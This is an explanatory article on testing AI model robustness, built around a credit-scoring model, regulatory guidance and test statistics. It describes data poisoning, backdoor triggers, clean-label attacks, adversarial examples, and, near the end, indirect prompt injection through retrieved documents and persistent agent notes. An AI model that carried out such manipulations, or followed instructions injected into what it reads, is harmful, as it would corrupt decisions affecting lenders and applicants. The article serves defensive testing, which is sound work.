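# Robustness to Extreme Inputs and Data Manipulation as a Test of AI Reliability

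## What it means to judge a model's reliability by its robustness

Robustness testing measures how an artificial intelligence (AI) model performs when its inputs, data or surroundings depart from normal. Developers usually test a model on examples from the same source as its training data. A good score on those examples does not show how the model will handle inputs far outside the usual range or data that someone has tampered with. Engineers, security researchers and regulators test for both, but disagree about which tests matter most and what kind of model is likely to pass them.

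A lender trains a model on past loans to predict whether borrowers will repay, and the model is correct for 80% of several thousand past applicants held out for testing. Then a clerk omits the decimal point from an income of 64,000.00, so the model receives an income of 6,400,000, a hundred times too high. Suppose the model is a logistic regression, which multiplies each input by a fixed weight and adds the results to get the log-odds of repayment. If every 64,000 of income adds 0.3 to that sum, the error adds almost 30. That multiplies the odds of repayment by about eight trillion, and no history of missed payments elsewhere in the application could outweigh it.

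Some months later the lender retrains the model on newer records, in which someone has relabelled a group of defaulted loans as repaid. The new model approves applicants who resemble that group. If the lender's test applicants come from the same altered records, the accuracy score may hardly change.

Real loan records contain figures like the clerk's. In *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring*, Niewzwaag, Veth and colleagues (2026) worked with 396,030 loans from the American platform Lending Club. The median annual income was $64,000 and the highest was $8,706,582, about 136 times as much. The median debt-to-income ratio was 16.91 and the highest was 9,999, which looks more like a placeholder than a real ratio. *When AI Meets Wall Street* (2026), a survey of AI in finance, describes the same attack as in the altered records, where someone inverts the default labels on chosen past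 borrowers so that a credit model approves risky loans or turns good borrowers away.

Accuracy is how close a model's results are to the true values. For yes-or-no predictions, it is the share the model gets right. Reliability is how dependably a system performs its intended function under stated conditions over a stated period. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), takes a very similar definition from an international standard. Robustness is how well performance holds up when inputs, data or surroundings depart from normal. The lender's first model was accurate on ordinary applicants but not robust to a missing decimal point. Whether it was also unreliable depends on whether the lender had promised that it would work for such an income.

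Robustness is only one part of reliability. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) divide reliability into consistency across repeated runs, robustness, predictability (whether a system's stated confidence matches its success) and safety (how bad its failures are). They ran 15 language models as agents, which are programs that carry out tasks with software tools. Most models scored near the maximum for coping with tool failures and changed data formats, yet agents that could solve a task often failed it on another run. Passing a robustness test therefore supports only part of a claim of reliability, though failing one can still count against it.

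### What a reliability claim has to contain

Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) argue in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* that a reliability claim is meaningful only when it comes with a definition of failure, an operating envelope and evidence. The operating envelope is the stated range of inputs, users and conditions that the claim covers.

For the loan model, the lender might define failure as approving a borrower who defaults, and might count refusing a good borrower as a separate failure that costs less. The envelope might cover personal loans up to $40,000 and incomes up to $500,000. An income of $6.4 million lies outside it, so the application should go to a person. Returning a confident score would be a failure even if the applicant turned out to be rich and repaid the loan.

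Pan and colleagues make a claim of this kind about self-driving cars that four companies tested on California's public roads between December 2017 and November 2019. They count a failure whenever a car leaves autonomous mode, which is called a disengagement and need not involve a crash. Zoox had 0.593 disengagements per thousand miles, about seven times Waymo's rate of 0.083, even though Waymo recorded more in total (224, against 58 for Zoox). Waymo's rate also fell over the period, but by too little to distinguish from chance, so Pan and colleagues advise continuing to monitor it and not announcing progress. They acknowledge that their definition misses dangerous driving in which nobody took over.

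On their account, evidence also holds only while the system and its conditions stay materially the same, so the lender's test of the first loan model does not apply to the retrained one. Pan and colleagues include adversarial conditions in the envelope, whereas Rabanser and colleagues exclude deliberate attacks from their measure and NIST lists data poisoning under security.

### Natural extremes, altered inputs and altered training data

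An extreme input is a value, or a combination of values, at or beyond the edge of what a model's developers built or trained it for. Combinations are easy to overlook because each value can be ordinary on its own. For example, a loan applicant can be 22 or have a 25-year credit history, but not both. Natural extremes arise without any intent to harm, from typing errors, unusual people, faulty sensors and changes in the world.

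Data manipulation means deliberately altering a model's training data, stored data or live inputs to change what the model does. An adversarial example is a live input that someone has altered, often slightly, to make a trained model err. Niewzwaag and colleagues built such examples with several methods, including DeepFool, which approximates the model's decision boundary near one applicant by a straight line, takes the smallest step that should cross the line, and repeats until the decision changes. They let DeepFool alter only entries that an applicant could plausibly misstate, such as income and debt-to-income ratio.

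That restriction is part of the threat model, a description of what an attacker wants, knows and can change. Here the attacker wants a loan, can misstate a few entries, and knows the model's internal workings. Few real applicants have that knowledge, so the results describe a well-informed cheat better than a typical one. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin and colleagues, 2026), a draft NIST taxonomy open for comment until December 18, similarly classifies attacks by the stage at which they occur and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge.

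Data poisoning is manipulation of the data a model learns from. Its simplest form is label flipping, as with the relabelled loans. Poisoning can also plant a backdoor, which is behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular signal, called the trigger. *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describes backdoors in models that take labelled example rows as input when making a prediction. The attacker adds a trigger to some of the example rows and labels them benign, then submits a malicious row with the same trigger.

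One version of the trigger sets the chosen features to 10 on a standardised scale, which is ten standard deviations above the average. That is an extreme input, so a simple range check might catch it. Another version adds as little as 0.25 to the features, and a range check would probably miss it.

Errors and manipulation can produce identical inputs. An income of 6,400,000 looks the same whether a clerk mistyped it or an applicant lied. But their expected frequency differs, because clerical errors occur at a roughly steady rate, while an applicant who finds a false figure that works can use it again and tell others.

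### The basic measures

Clean accuracy is accuracy on unaltered inputs. The robustness ratio compares it with accuracy under some disturbance. In the form that Rabanser and colleagues use, it is

$$R=\min\left(\frac{\text{accuracy under disturbance}}{\text{normal accuracy}},\ 1\right)$$

If the loan model gets 80% of ordinary applicants right and 72% of applicants whose data has been disturbed, the ratio is 0.72 / 0.80 = 0.90, so the model has kept 90% of its normal accuracy. Rabanser and colleagues compute this ratio separately for tool failures, altered data formats and reworded instructions.

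The cap at 1 covers cases where a model scores higher on altered data than on clean data. Niewzwaag and colleagues trained one model partly on applicants altered by the fast gradient sign method, which changes each permitted entry by a fixed amount in the direction that makes repayment look more likely. That model scored 0.846 on clean applicants and 0.898 on altered ones, an uncapped ratio of 1.06. They attribute this to the model having learned to recognise the regular shift that the attack leaves in the data.

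The ratio also depends on which kind of performance is used to calculate it. In *Lost in Vagueness*, Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025) separate "robustness of what" (the aspect of performance that must stay stable) from "robustness to what" (the disturbances it must withstand), and they argue that a robustness claim must specify both. The figures below show why. They come from a transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, which Niewzwaag and colleagues trained on unaltered loan data and then attacked with DeepFool. The ratios are calculated from their figures.

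| Measure | Unaltered applicants | After DeepFool | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.824 | 0.774 | 0.94 |
| Share of defaulters caught | 0.759 | 0.505 | 0.67 |
| Share of repaying borrowers recognised | 0.840 | 0.840 | 1.00 |

The model looks robust when measured by accuracy, but it has lost a third of its performance on defaults, the outcome a lender fears most. Only about a fifth of these borrowers defaulted, so the accuracy figure mostly reflects how the model classifies those who repaid. A lender who approved everybody would be right about 80% of the time, more often than the model under attack.

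Attack success rate is the share of attempts in which an attack produces the behaviour the attacker wanted. Here the attacker wants future defaulters to pass, and 49.5% did under attack. But 24.1% passed without an attack, so the meaning of an attack success rate depends on whether it includes them.

How to measure the effect of poisoning depends on the attacker's goal. Label flipping is usually meant to make the model worse overall, which can be measured by accuracy on clean test data. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) reports that flipping 20% of the training labels cut a logistic regression's accuracy on images of handwritten digits from about 0.90 to 0.83, a ratio of 0.92. A backdoor has no effect until the trigger appears, so it can leave accuracy on clean data unchanged. *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* therefore measures attack success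 on rows with the trigger and accuracy on rows without it.

### What a written criterion looks like

The Digital Transformation Agency's *Australian Government AI technical standard* (2025) turns some of these ideas into instructions for government agencies. Its Statement 28 covers tests for safety, robustness and reliability. Under criterion 103, agencies must test the reliability of an AI system's output with extended stress tests, simulated edge cases and extreme operating conditions. Under criterion 104, they should do adversarial testing, in which testers try to break the system's security and privacy measures. The standard's examples include dataset poisoning and backdoor attacks before and during training, and altered inputs after training.

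To meet the standard, an agency has to satisfy the "must" criteria and ought to satisfy the "should" criteria. It could therefore conform to Statement 28 without running a poisoning test, but it would have to test extreme conditions.

Statement 28 doesn't quantify how extreme the conditions should be or set a pass mark. Tamponi and colleagues make a similar complaint about the European Union's AI Act, which requires an appropriate level of robustness from high-risk systems without giving metrics or thresholds. Some vagueness is hard to avoid in a document that covers both chatbots and benefit assessments, but it means the agency has to set the conditions and the pass mark itself. For a loan model, the agency might require that, for incomes up to $500,000, the share of defaulters caught under the listed disturbances stays above 95% of its normal level, and that applications with higher incomes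 go to an officer. A bank would also have to check its supervisor's rules on extreme values.

### Three meanings of "simple"

Much of the argument about dependable models turns on whether a simple one is safer, and people use the word for three different properties.

One is having few parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. A logistic regression with 30 inputs has 31 of them, and a large neural network may have billions. The count is only a rough guide to capacity, which is how complicated a function a model can represent. For example, a rule that sorts points on a line by the sign of sin(θx) has a single parameter, θ, yet with the right θ it can reproduce any labelling of a suitably chosen set of points, however large the set.

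"Simple" can also mean easy for a person to interpret. Small models are often simple in this sense, but not always. Loan amount and monthly instalment rise and fall together, so a logistic regression that uses both may give one a large positive weight and the other a large negative one, and either weight would be misleading if read alone. A book of 500 lending rules is much larger, but a loan officer can look up the rule that decided a case.

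The remaining meaning is easy to verify. Verification, in the definition the Digital Transformation Agency adopts, is confirmation by objective evidence that a system fulfils specified requirements. The strongest evidence is a certificate, a mathematical guarantee that no manipulation within a stated limit can change a given output. For a linear model the calculation takes one line. If an applicant can shift each input by at most ε, the score can move by at most

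$$\varepsilon \sum_i |w_i|$$

where the w's are the weights on those inputs. With weights of 2, −1, 0.5 and 1.5 and a limit of 0.1, the score can move by at most 0.5, so an applicant who falls short of approval by 0.6 cannot cheat their way in. Large neural networks are usually much harder to check, though designers can build one whose layers never stretch the distance between two inputs, and a short certificate then exists for it too. A certificate of this kind covers altered inputs only. If someone poisoned the records that produced the weights, the arithmetic is still correct and the weights are wrong.

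### Four views of what makes a model dependable

Some argue that developers should test a model across the whole range of inputs it may receive, and beyond it, until they know where the model stops working. Others argue that only a determined attempt to break the model, through its inputs or its training data, shows whether people can depend on it. Advocates of simplicity prefer the simplest model that does the job adequately, because people can understand and check it. Their critics reply that a model needs enough capacity to be robust, because a function that stays correct under disturbance can be more complicated than one that is correct only on ordinary inputs.

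## The case for testing inputs across and beyond the normal range

Bank supervisors and reliability engineers assume that every model fails somewhere. Developers fit a model to the data they have, and nobody can make it right for every input it might receive. On this view, the lender needs a limit it can trust, such as the $500,000 in its envelope, and the model doesn't have to be able to judge an income of $6.4 million. Without that limit, the lender can't tell which applicants to send to a loan officer.

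Accuracy on ordinary test data is a poor guide to how extreme an input must be before a model fails. Suppose one loan applicant in a thousand has an extreme income and the model gets every one of them wrong. Its accuracy falls by at most 0.1 percentage points, which the lender would probably attribute to chance.

This kind of testing also only requires a tester to submit inputs and look at the outputs. It can therefore be used even on a neural network whose workings nobody at the lender understands.

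### What US supervisors asked for in 2011

American bank supervisors took this view in guidance that was in force from 2011 until April 2026. The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, jointly issued the *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), usually called SR 11-7 after the number of the Federal Reserve's cover letter. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which supervises many state-chartered banks, adopted it in 2017 with technical changes. The FDIC's version, *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, called on banks to try extreme input values to find "any boundaries of model effectiveness", to test models in conditions outside ordinary expectations, and to keep validating them in good times, when estimates of risk can become too optimistic.

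Where it suited the model, banks were to use sensitivity analysis, which means changing an input slightly and checking that the output changes by about as much as expected. A version of the loan model with invented weights shows how this works:

$$z = 2 + 0.3\,\frac{\text{income}}{64{,}000} - 0.03\,D - 0.8\,M - 0.02\,\frac{\text{loan}}{1{,}000}$$

Here z is the log-odds of repayment, D is the debt-to-income ratio in percent and M is the number of recent missed payments. The estimated chance of repayment is 1/(1 + e<sup>−z</sup>), and the lender approves anyone at 75% or above. A typical applicant earns $64,000, has a debt-to-income ratio of 17% and no recent missed payments, and wants to borrow $15,000. That gives z = 1.49, or a chance of 82%. Raising the income by 1% raises the chance by less than 0.05 percentage points, so the model is stable for this applicant. If the same change had moved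 the estimate by ten percentage points, the lender would have reason to worry.

The agencies added that varying several inputs together can reveal unexpected interactions. In the loan model, raising the typical applicant's income to $500,000 lifts the estimate from 82% to 97%. Adding three missed payments to the typical record cuts it to 29%. A tester who had tried each change only separately might add their effects and expect about 44% for someone with both, which would mean a refusal. The model actually gives 76% and approves the loan.

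Stress tests over a wide range of inputs, including extremes, were meant to establish which inputs are acceptable and where the model becomes unstable or inaccurate. Management then had to have a plan for responding to the results. The FDIC text lists four responses to poor results: modify the model, rely on it less, limit its use, or develop a new approach. If a model works well only within a certain range of inputs, the bank should watch for live cases near or outside that range.

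### What the 2026 revision keeps and leaves out

On April 17, 2026, the three agencies replaced SR 11-7 with a much shorter document, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), known as SR 26-2. Testing is still a core part of development, and validation is still supposed to identify a model's limitations. The agencies' examples of testing include trying the model on held-out data and on later periods, comparing alternative assumptions, and critically assessing the inputs. The agencies also mention outlier analysis and suggest limiting the use of a model that a bank has to deploy before validation is complete.

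SR 26-2 does not mention extreme input values, sensitivity analysis or stress testing. It also omits the earlier advice to vary several inputs at once and to watch for live inputs near the model's limits. Outlier analysis is only a partial substitute for extreme-value tests. The agencies list it among the ways to compare a model's outputs with real outcomes, so it covers unusual cases that have already happened, while extreme-value tests are mainly useful for those that haven't.

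None of this forbids the older tests, and a bank could reasonably decide that it cannot identify a model's limitations without them. The agencies want practices to fit each bank's risks, and they tie the rigour of testing to a model's importance and complexity, which they still treat as a source of risk. But a bank can now skip the tests more easily. The Federal Reserve expects SR 26-2 to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and a bank that departs from it will not face supervisory criticism for that alone, though supervisors can still act against unsafe practices that stem from poor management of model risk. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin issued the same day, also withdrew the agency's examiners' booklet on the subject and its 1997 guidance on examining credit scoring models.

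A footnote in SR 26-2 excludes generative AI, which produces text or other content, and agentic AI, on the grounds that both are new and changing fast. The guidance therefore covers a neural network that scores loans but not a language model that reads applicants' letters. The OCC (2026) partly filled that gap in November with an examiner framework that calls AI "super intelligence". According to *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, the framework creates no new expectations for banks. But its components include testing, and it suggests that monitoring may cover rare events that could cause material harm as well as average performance.

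Under the UK Prudential Regulation Authority's *Model risk management principles for banks*, developers should use sensitivity analysis to find the "model operating boundaries" within which they expect acceptable performance. *Guideline E-23*, from Canada's Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions, explicitly covers AI models and takes effect on May 1, 2027. It calls for checks for outliers, missing values and inconsistent data, but does not spell out tests at extreme values.

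### Designing an extreme-value test

Few of these documents explain the mechanics of testing, so a lender has to work out most of them itself. The tester starts with the envelope, recording each input's unit, its lowest and highest acceptable values, and the reason for each limit. The $40,000 limit on loans is a product rule. The $500,000 limit on income is a judgement about evidence, and the lender might set it at the level above which it has too few records of past borrowers to check the model. A wider envelope sends fewer people to an officer but needs more evidence. Some limits connect two inputs, such as age and length of credit history.

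The tester should next try values at each limit, just inside it and just outside it. Programmers often get limits wrong by one step, such as by writing "less than" where they meant "at most", and only values at or next to the limit expose that mistake. The tester should also try values much further out that real errors could produce. For example, an extra zero multiplies an income by ten, and a missing decimal point can multiply it by a hundred.

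A handful of such values may show that a model fails without showing where the failure starts. The loan model refuses an applicant with three missed payments at $64,000 but approves the same applicant at $500,000. Repeatedly testing the midpoint and keeping the half that contains the change locates the switch to within $1,000 in nine runs, at about $492,500, slightly inside the envelope. This halving method assumes that the decision changes only once between the two ends, which is true of this model but may not be of a neural network.

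The tester then combines extreme values. A high income with several missed payments is unusual but possible. A 22-year-old can't have a 25-year credit history, but a record can still contain those values. The tester should include both cases and require the model to give a sensible estimate for the unusual applicant and reject the impossible record.

Testing beyond the normal range also includes malformed inputs, such as blanks, negative counts, text in a number field, placeholders like 9,999, and monthly incomes in a field meant for annual ones. Pan and colleagues treat deliberate error injection as a form of accelerated testing, in which engineers stress a product harder than its users would so that failures appear sooner. The failure rate in an accelerated test isn't the rate in use, so to estimate the latter, the lender also needs to know how often real applications contain such errors.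 If the system mishandles 40% of injected errors, and one real application in 2,000 contains such an error, about one application in 5,000 will go wrong for that reason.

A harder problem is deciding what counts as correct when no true answer exists. The lender may never have lent to anyone with an income of $500,000 and three missed payments, so it can't look up what happened. It can still require that, with everything else equal, another missed payment never raises the estimated chance of repayment, a property called monotonicity. It can also require that converting an income from dollars to cents and back changes nothing. Software engineers call tests that check such relations between outputs metamorphic tests.

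Such relations are necessary but weak. The loan model satisfies monotonicity at an income of $6.4 million because a higher income still gives a higher score, but the score is absurd. Outside the envelope, the model usually should not score the application but send it to a fallback, such as review by an officer. Pan and colleagues likewise count it as a success when a generative system detects that its reasoning lacks support and passes the case to a person. But a system that refers everybody would pass every such test, so the lender also needs to limit referrals of ordinary applicants to, say, 2%.

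Testers have to set the pass mark before they see the results, because otherwise they can easily persuade themselves that a failed case was unrealistic. The Federal Reserve's 2011 letter refers to "predetermined thresholds of acceptability", and the PRA wants banks to monitor live models against thresholds based on the tests used in development. For hard rules, such as never approving an application outside the envelope, the pass mark can be zero failures. For estimates inside the envelope, it will normally be a rate, such as keeping the share of defaulters caught above 95% of its normal level.

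### The loan model at its limits

Suppose the lender accepts incomes from $10,000 to $500,000, debt-to-income ratios from 0 to 60, and loans from $1,000 to $40,000. Its policy forbids automatic approval after three missed payments. In each test below, inputs that the table doesn't mention keep their typical values, and the model runs without input checks.

| Test | Required behaviour | Estimate and decision | Result |
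|---|---|---|---|
| Income $499,000, then $500,000 | Estimate no lower than at $64,000 | 97% both times, approve | Pass |
| Income $501,000 | Refer to officer | 97%, approve | Fail |
| Income $6,400,000, three missed payments | Refer to officer | Over 99.9%, approve | Fail |
| Income $500,000, three missed payments | No automatic approval | 76%, approve | Fail |
| Loan of $40,000 | Estimate no higher than for $15,000 | 73%, refuse | Pass |
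| Debt-to-income ratio 9,999 | Treat as missing, refer | Almost 0%, refuse | Fail |
| Income blank, read as zero | Refer to officer | 77%, approve | Fail |
| Monthly income, $5,333 | Refer to officer | 77%, approve | Fail |
| Missed payments −1 | Refer to officer | 91%, approve | Fail |

The blank income test may have the most worrying result. The model approves a loan to someone with no recorded income because income has a modest weight and the applicant is otherwise typical. Nobody would notice this from the weights unless they thought to test an income of zero.

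A simple check on each input before scoring would prevent six of the seven failures. It would also catch the monthly income in the table, but only because $5,333 is below the lower limit. If someone who earns $180,000 a year entered their monthly income of $15,000, the check would miss the error. To catch it, the lender needs to compare fields. Debt payments of $2,500 a month against a stated annual income of $15,000 give a ratio of 200%, which should prompt the lender to question the entry.

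Input checks can't fix the remaining failure, because an income of $500,000 and three missed payments are both permitted values. The lender has to change the model or add a rule. If income is counted only up to $200,000, the estimate for this applicant falls to 43%, while someone with the same income and no missed payments still gets 89%. The lender would then have to repeat the ordinary accuracy test, because the cap also changes the scores of well-paid applicants for whom the model used to be correct.

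### How much a clean result proves

Suppose the improved system passes 300 tests in a row. If its true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for p gives

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. With 300 clean trials the lender can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%, meaning that a system with a higher rate would produce such a clean run less than 5% of the time. To get the bound down to one in 10,000 it would need 30,000 clean trials. A single failure among the 300 would raise the bound to about 1.6%.

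The formula applies only to trials that are independent and drawn at random from the cases the claim covers. A list of boundary values meets neither condition, so it is good for finding faults, but the lender can't calculate a failure rate from nine chosen tests, or from 300. If the 300 trials are ten near-identical versions of each of 30 kinds of error, and the versions always pass or fail together, the lender effectively has 30 trials and a bound of about 10%. Pan and colleagues describe a related problem in systems of several AI agents, where agents built on the same model tend to fail together, so engineers can't simply multiply their separate failure rates.

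Random samples also need to be drawn from the group being tested. If 1% of applicants earn more than $250,000, a random sample of 300 applicants will include about three of them, too few to show much about high earners. The lender can instead sample 300 high earners directly. The 1% bound then applies to that group, and the lender can weight it by the group's share of all applicants.

The rule of three also gives no information about how extreme future inputs will be. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics concerned with very large and very small observations, helps with that. A theorem from the mid-1970s shows that, for a wide class of distributions, the amounts by which values exceed a high threshold u follow approximately one family of curves, the generalised Pareto distribution. If a share p<sub>u</sub> of applicants exceed u, then for a larger value x

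$$P(X > x) \approx p_u\left(1 + \xi\,\frac{x-u}{\sigma}\right)^{-1/\xi}$$

where σ sets the scale and ξ the heaviness of the tail. When ξ is close to zero, extremes die off exponentially. When it is positive they die off much more slowly, and when it is negative there is a maximum that no value can exceed.

Suppose 1% of a lender's 10,000 past applicants earn more than $250,000, and the lender fits a generalized Pareto distribution to those hundred incomes, with scale σ = $100,000 and shape ξ = 0.4. About one applicant in 570 should then earn more than $500,000. If the lender refers these applicants to a loan officer, 50,000 applications a year would produce roughly 88 referrals, which an officer could handle. About one applicant in 18,000 should earn more than $2 million. That is two or three a year, so the lender ought to test at that level. If it had assumed an exponential tail with the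 same scale, it would have estimated one in four billion and probably not tested there.

These estimates are fragile. With a hundred observations, the 95% range for ξ runs from about 0.13 to 0.67. Even with σ held fixed, the frequency of incomes above $2 million could then be anywhere from one in 4,500 to one in 900,000. The FDIC text warns that an extreme point on a modelled distribution may not be a cautious choice if the distribution itself is wrong. Extreme value theory also assumes that future extremes arise in the same way as past ones, so it can extrapolate to higher real incomes but can't predict that a supplier will start sending 9,999 for "unknown". Knowing how often an input will occur also doesn't tell the lender whether the model handles it correctly.

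### Missed cases and too many combinations

Critics object that a list of extreme inputs covers only the errors its author thought of. Someone who thinks of lost decimal points may not think of monthly incomes, and a clean result on the list is no evidence about errors missing from it. The objection is serious, and the replies to it only partly solve the problem.

Failure mode and effects analysis, which Pan and colleagues adapt to AI, is a systematic way to list possible failures. A team goes through the parts of a system and asks how each could fail, what would cause the failure, how to detect it and which control would limit the harm. Scenario design starts from events instead. A recession scenario, for example, lowers incomes and raises debt ratios and missed payments, so several inputs change together in a plausible way. The PRA asks for scenarios that cover changes in the economy and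 in the bank's products and customers. People still have to think of the scenarios, but they are often better at imagining a recession than at choosing values for 30 separate inputs.

Search-based testing automates part of the work. The tester writes a rule, such as no approval after three missed payments, and a measure of how close an application comes to breaking it. The program generates random applications within the envelope, keeps those that come closest, alters them slightly and repeats. On the original loan model, it would soon surpass the tester's own example of 76% by finding an applicant with an income of $500,000, no debts and a request for $1,000, whom the model rates at 87%. Someone would have to judge whether such a person would ever apply. More importantly, the search can only find violations of rules that somebody wrote down. It is still useful because the lender probably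 has only a few dozen rules to think of, while the possible inputs are endless.

The other objection is that there are too many combinations to test. With 30 inputs and five test values for each, there are 5<sup>30</sup> combinations, or about 9 × 10<sup>20</sup>. Testing them all would take almost 30 million years at a million tests a second. Software testers often only test every pair of values from two different inputs, which in this case means 10,875 pairs. Each test covers 435 pairs, so fewer than a hundred well-chosen tests can cover them all.

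Pairwise testing assumes that a failure needs only two inputs to coincide and that the other inputs won't hide it. The loan model violates the second assumption. Its worst pair is an income of $500,000 with three missed payments, but if the test containing this pair also sets the debt-to-income ratio to 60, the estimate drops to 46%, the model refuses the loan and the test passes. Testers can do better when a model is monotonic. If each input can only push the estimate one way, the highest estimate must lie at one corner of the envelope, so a single test there is enough. Many complex models aren't guaranteed to be monotonic, and testers can only sample their joint extremes rather than cover them all.

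Run-time limits partly address both objections because the lender can refuse to score what it hasn't tested. Engineers often use the Mahalanobis distance to catch odd combinations of ordinary values. It measures how far a case is from the average, allowing for how inputs vary together. Suppose age and length of credit history have a correlation of 0.8. An applicant two standard deviations above average on both has a distance of 2.1. An applicant two above on history and two below on age has a distance of 6.3. The system can send the second record to an officer even though each value is acceptable alone.

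Limits of this kind cause little trouble while inputs rarely cross them. When a recession or a change in a supplier's data format pushes thousands of applicants past the limits in the same week, the officers can't cope, which is a good reason for the contingency plans that OSFI requires. Refusal is also less useful for a self-driving car, which can't stop in traffic and wait for a person. The method works best when inputs have units and limits, as they do on a loan form but not in a message typed to a chatbot. Testers can still inject known faults into a language model's work, as Rabanser and colleagues did with tool failures and reworded instructions, but it is much harder to measure how far a reworded instruction is from normal than how far an income is.

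## The case for testing against a deliberate attacker

Tests at extreme values cover inputs that might arrive by accident. Security researchers argue that once an attacker chooses the input, the failure rate measured on accidental cases is a poor guide to how often the model will fail. Suppose the lender's model wrongly approves one application in 10,000, or about five bad loans a year at 50,000 applications. If a loan broker works out what those five applications have in common, he can submit the same combination for 200 clients. The model's failure rate among ordinary applicants is still one in 10,000, but it now fails on almost every application the broker sends.

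Testing with random errors can miss failures that a deliberate attacker could cause every time. In the earlier linear model, with weights of 2, −1, 0.5 and 1.5, an applicant who can shift each input by 0.1 can raise the score by at most 0.5. If the applicant is 0.45 short of approval and random errors move each input up or down by 0.1, only one of the 16 possible combinations of directions raises the score enough. An applicant who knows which way each input counts can pick that combination every time. With 30 equally weighted inputs and a shortfall only just within reach, random errors would lead to approval about once in a billion applications, so a tester who tried a million random combinations would almost certainly see no failure.

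If x is an application, y the right decision and f the model, ordinary testing estimates the first of these quantities and a security test the second:

$$P\big(f(x)\neq y\big)\qquad\qquad P\big(f(x+\delta)\neq y\ \text{ for some }\ \delta\in\Delta\big)$$

Δ is the set of changes the attacker can make, including no change, so the second quantity can't be smaller than the first, and it grows as Δ does. A security result without a stated Δ is close to meaningless, so these tests begin with a threat model.

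### Describing the attacker

The latest finished edition of NIST's taxonomy, which Hamin and colleagues published in March 2025, lists the options for each part of a threat model. An attack happens either during training or after deployment. The attacker may want to make the model useless (an availability breakdown), get particular wrong outputs from it (an integrity violation) or extract private information. For generative models, the taxonomy adds a fourth goal, misuse, which means getting around the developer's restrictions. The attacker's capabilities range from changing the training data, source code or model itself to only submitting queries. A white-box attacker knows everything about the system, a black-box attacker knows almost nothing and sees only its responses, and a gray-box attacker is somewhere in between.

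The lender has several possible attackers, and they call for different tests. A broker can alter live applications but sees only the decisions. An employee in the collections department can relabel past loans but may never see the model. A company that supplies credit records can change thousands of them, and it may know roughly what kind of model its customers train.

Black-box attackers, who can query a model but not see its internals, can still be effective. Hamin and colleagues report that recent methods can fool a classifier with relatively few queries, typically under 1,000. A lender that lets one broker submit unlimited trial applications therefore makes such an attack much easier.

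Real attackers also often use cruder methods than the ones in research papers. In one case in the taxonomy, researchers examined 4,600 web pages that a commercial phishing detector had marked as uncertain and found 100 adversarial examples. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images instead of using the optimisation methods common in the academic literature. The identity service ID.me recorded more than 80,000 attempts to fool its face checks in the second half of 2020, some by people wearing masks. A threat model that covers only mathematically sophisticated attackers can miss these simpler methods.

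### The main kinds of manipulation

| Manipulation | What the attacker must control | Intended effect | Would clean test data expose it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label flipping | Labels of some training records | Worse results overall or for one group | Usually, unless the group is small |
| Availability poisoning | Training records | A model too inaccurate to use | Usually |
| Targeted poisoning | Training records | Wrong answers on a few chosen cases | Rarely |
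| Backdoor | Training records and live inputs | The attacker's answer when the trigger appears | Rarely |
| Adversarial example | Live inputs | A wrong answer on the altered input | No |
| Tampered retrieval or memory | Documents or notes the model reads while answering | The attacker's answer to chosen questions | Only if the test uses the same documents |

The categories overlap because label flipping is a method, while availability and targeted attacks are defined by their aim. Availability attacks are the easiest to notice because they succeed only if they cause a large drop in the usual performance measures. But as with the lender's relabelled loans, the drop shows only if the test records are clean.

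Some poisoners can't change labels. In a clean-label attack, every altered record carries the label that an honest reviewer would give it, so checking the labels doesn't reveal the attack. Hamin and colleagues note that such attacks typically need more poisoned records than ordinary backdoors but assume a more realistic threat model, because outsiders can often submit data that somebody else labels.

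Poisoning is harder to carry out than tampering with a live input, because the attacker has to influence the training process. The documented cases mostly involve models that kept learning after release. In 2016, Microsoft took down its Tay chatbot after users poisoned it in less than 24 hours. At about the same time, attackers sent Gmail millions of emails to try to corrupt its spam filter. A lender that retrains its model every month on whatever data arrived the month before has a similar weakness.

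The last row of the table concerns retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program searches a store of documents and gives the language model the relevant ones along with the user's question. An attacker who can add to the store doesn't need to touch the training data, and the taxonomy describes a demonstration in which a single poisoned document was enough to serve several different goals. Language models receive instructions and data through the same channel, so a document can also contain commands that the model follows, which is called indirect prompt injection. If the lender's model reads applicants' letters, any applicant can attempt this. If the model is part of an agent that saves notes for later sessions, the tampering can persist in those notes after the letter is gone.

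Zhang, Li and colleagues argue in *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) that defences built for systems that take an input and return an output don't fully transfer to models that read outside data and act through tools. The lender would have to test the whole system, including the document store, and count how often a tampered document changes a decision or an action.

### A poisoning test, step by step

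A poisoning test measures how much altered data can enter training before the model's behaviour changes. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) defines most of the necessary measures, including attack success rate, performance on clean data, efficiency (the effect relative to the amount of data poisoned) and persistence (whether the effect survives later training or a defence).

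The lender starts with records it has good reason to trust, say 20,000, and sets aside a separate test set that nobody will alter. It trains a clean baseline several times with different random seeds (the starting numbers for the random choices made in training). Clean models trained with different seeds will differ slightly, and the lender needs to know by how much before it can attribute any difference to poisoned data.

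The testers then alter a small number of training records in line with the threat model and retrain, keeping the total number of records and all other settings the same. They repeat this with increasing numbers of altered records, using several random seeds for each number. Each seed also determines which records they alter. As a control, they can relabel the same number of records at random, without a trigger. If the control does as much harm as the attack, the testers have measured sensitivity to ordinary labelling mistakes. They do all of this on isolated copies so that no poisoned model can reach a customer.

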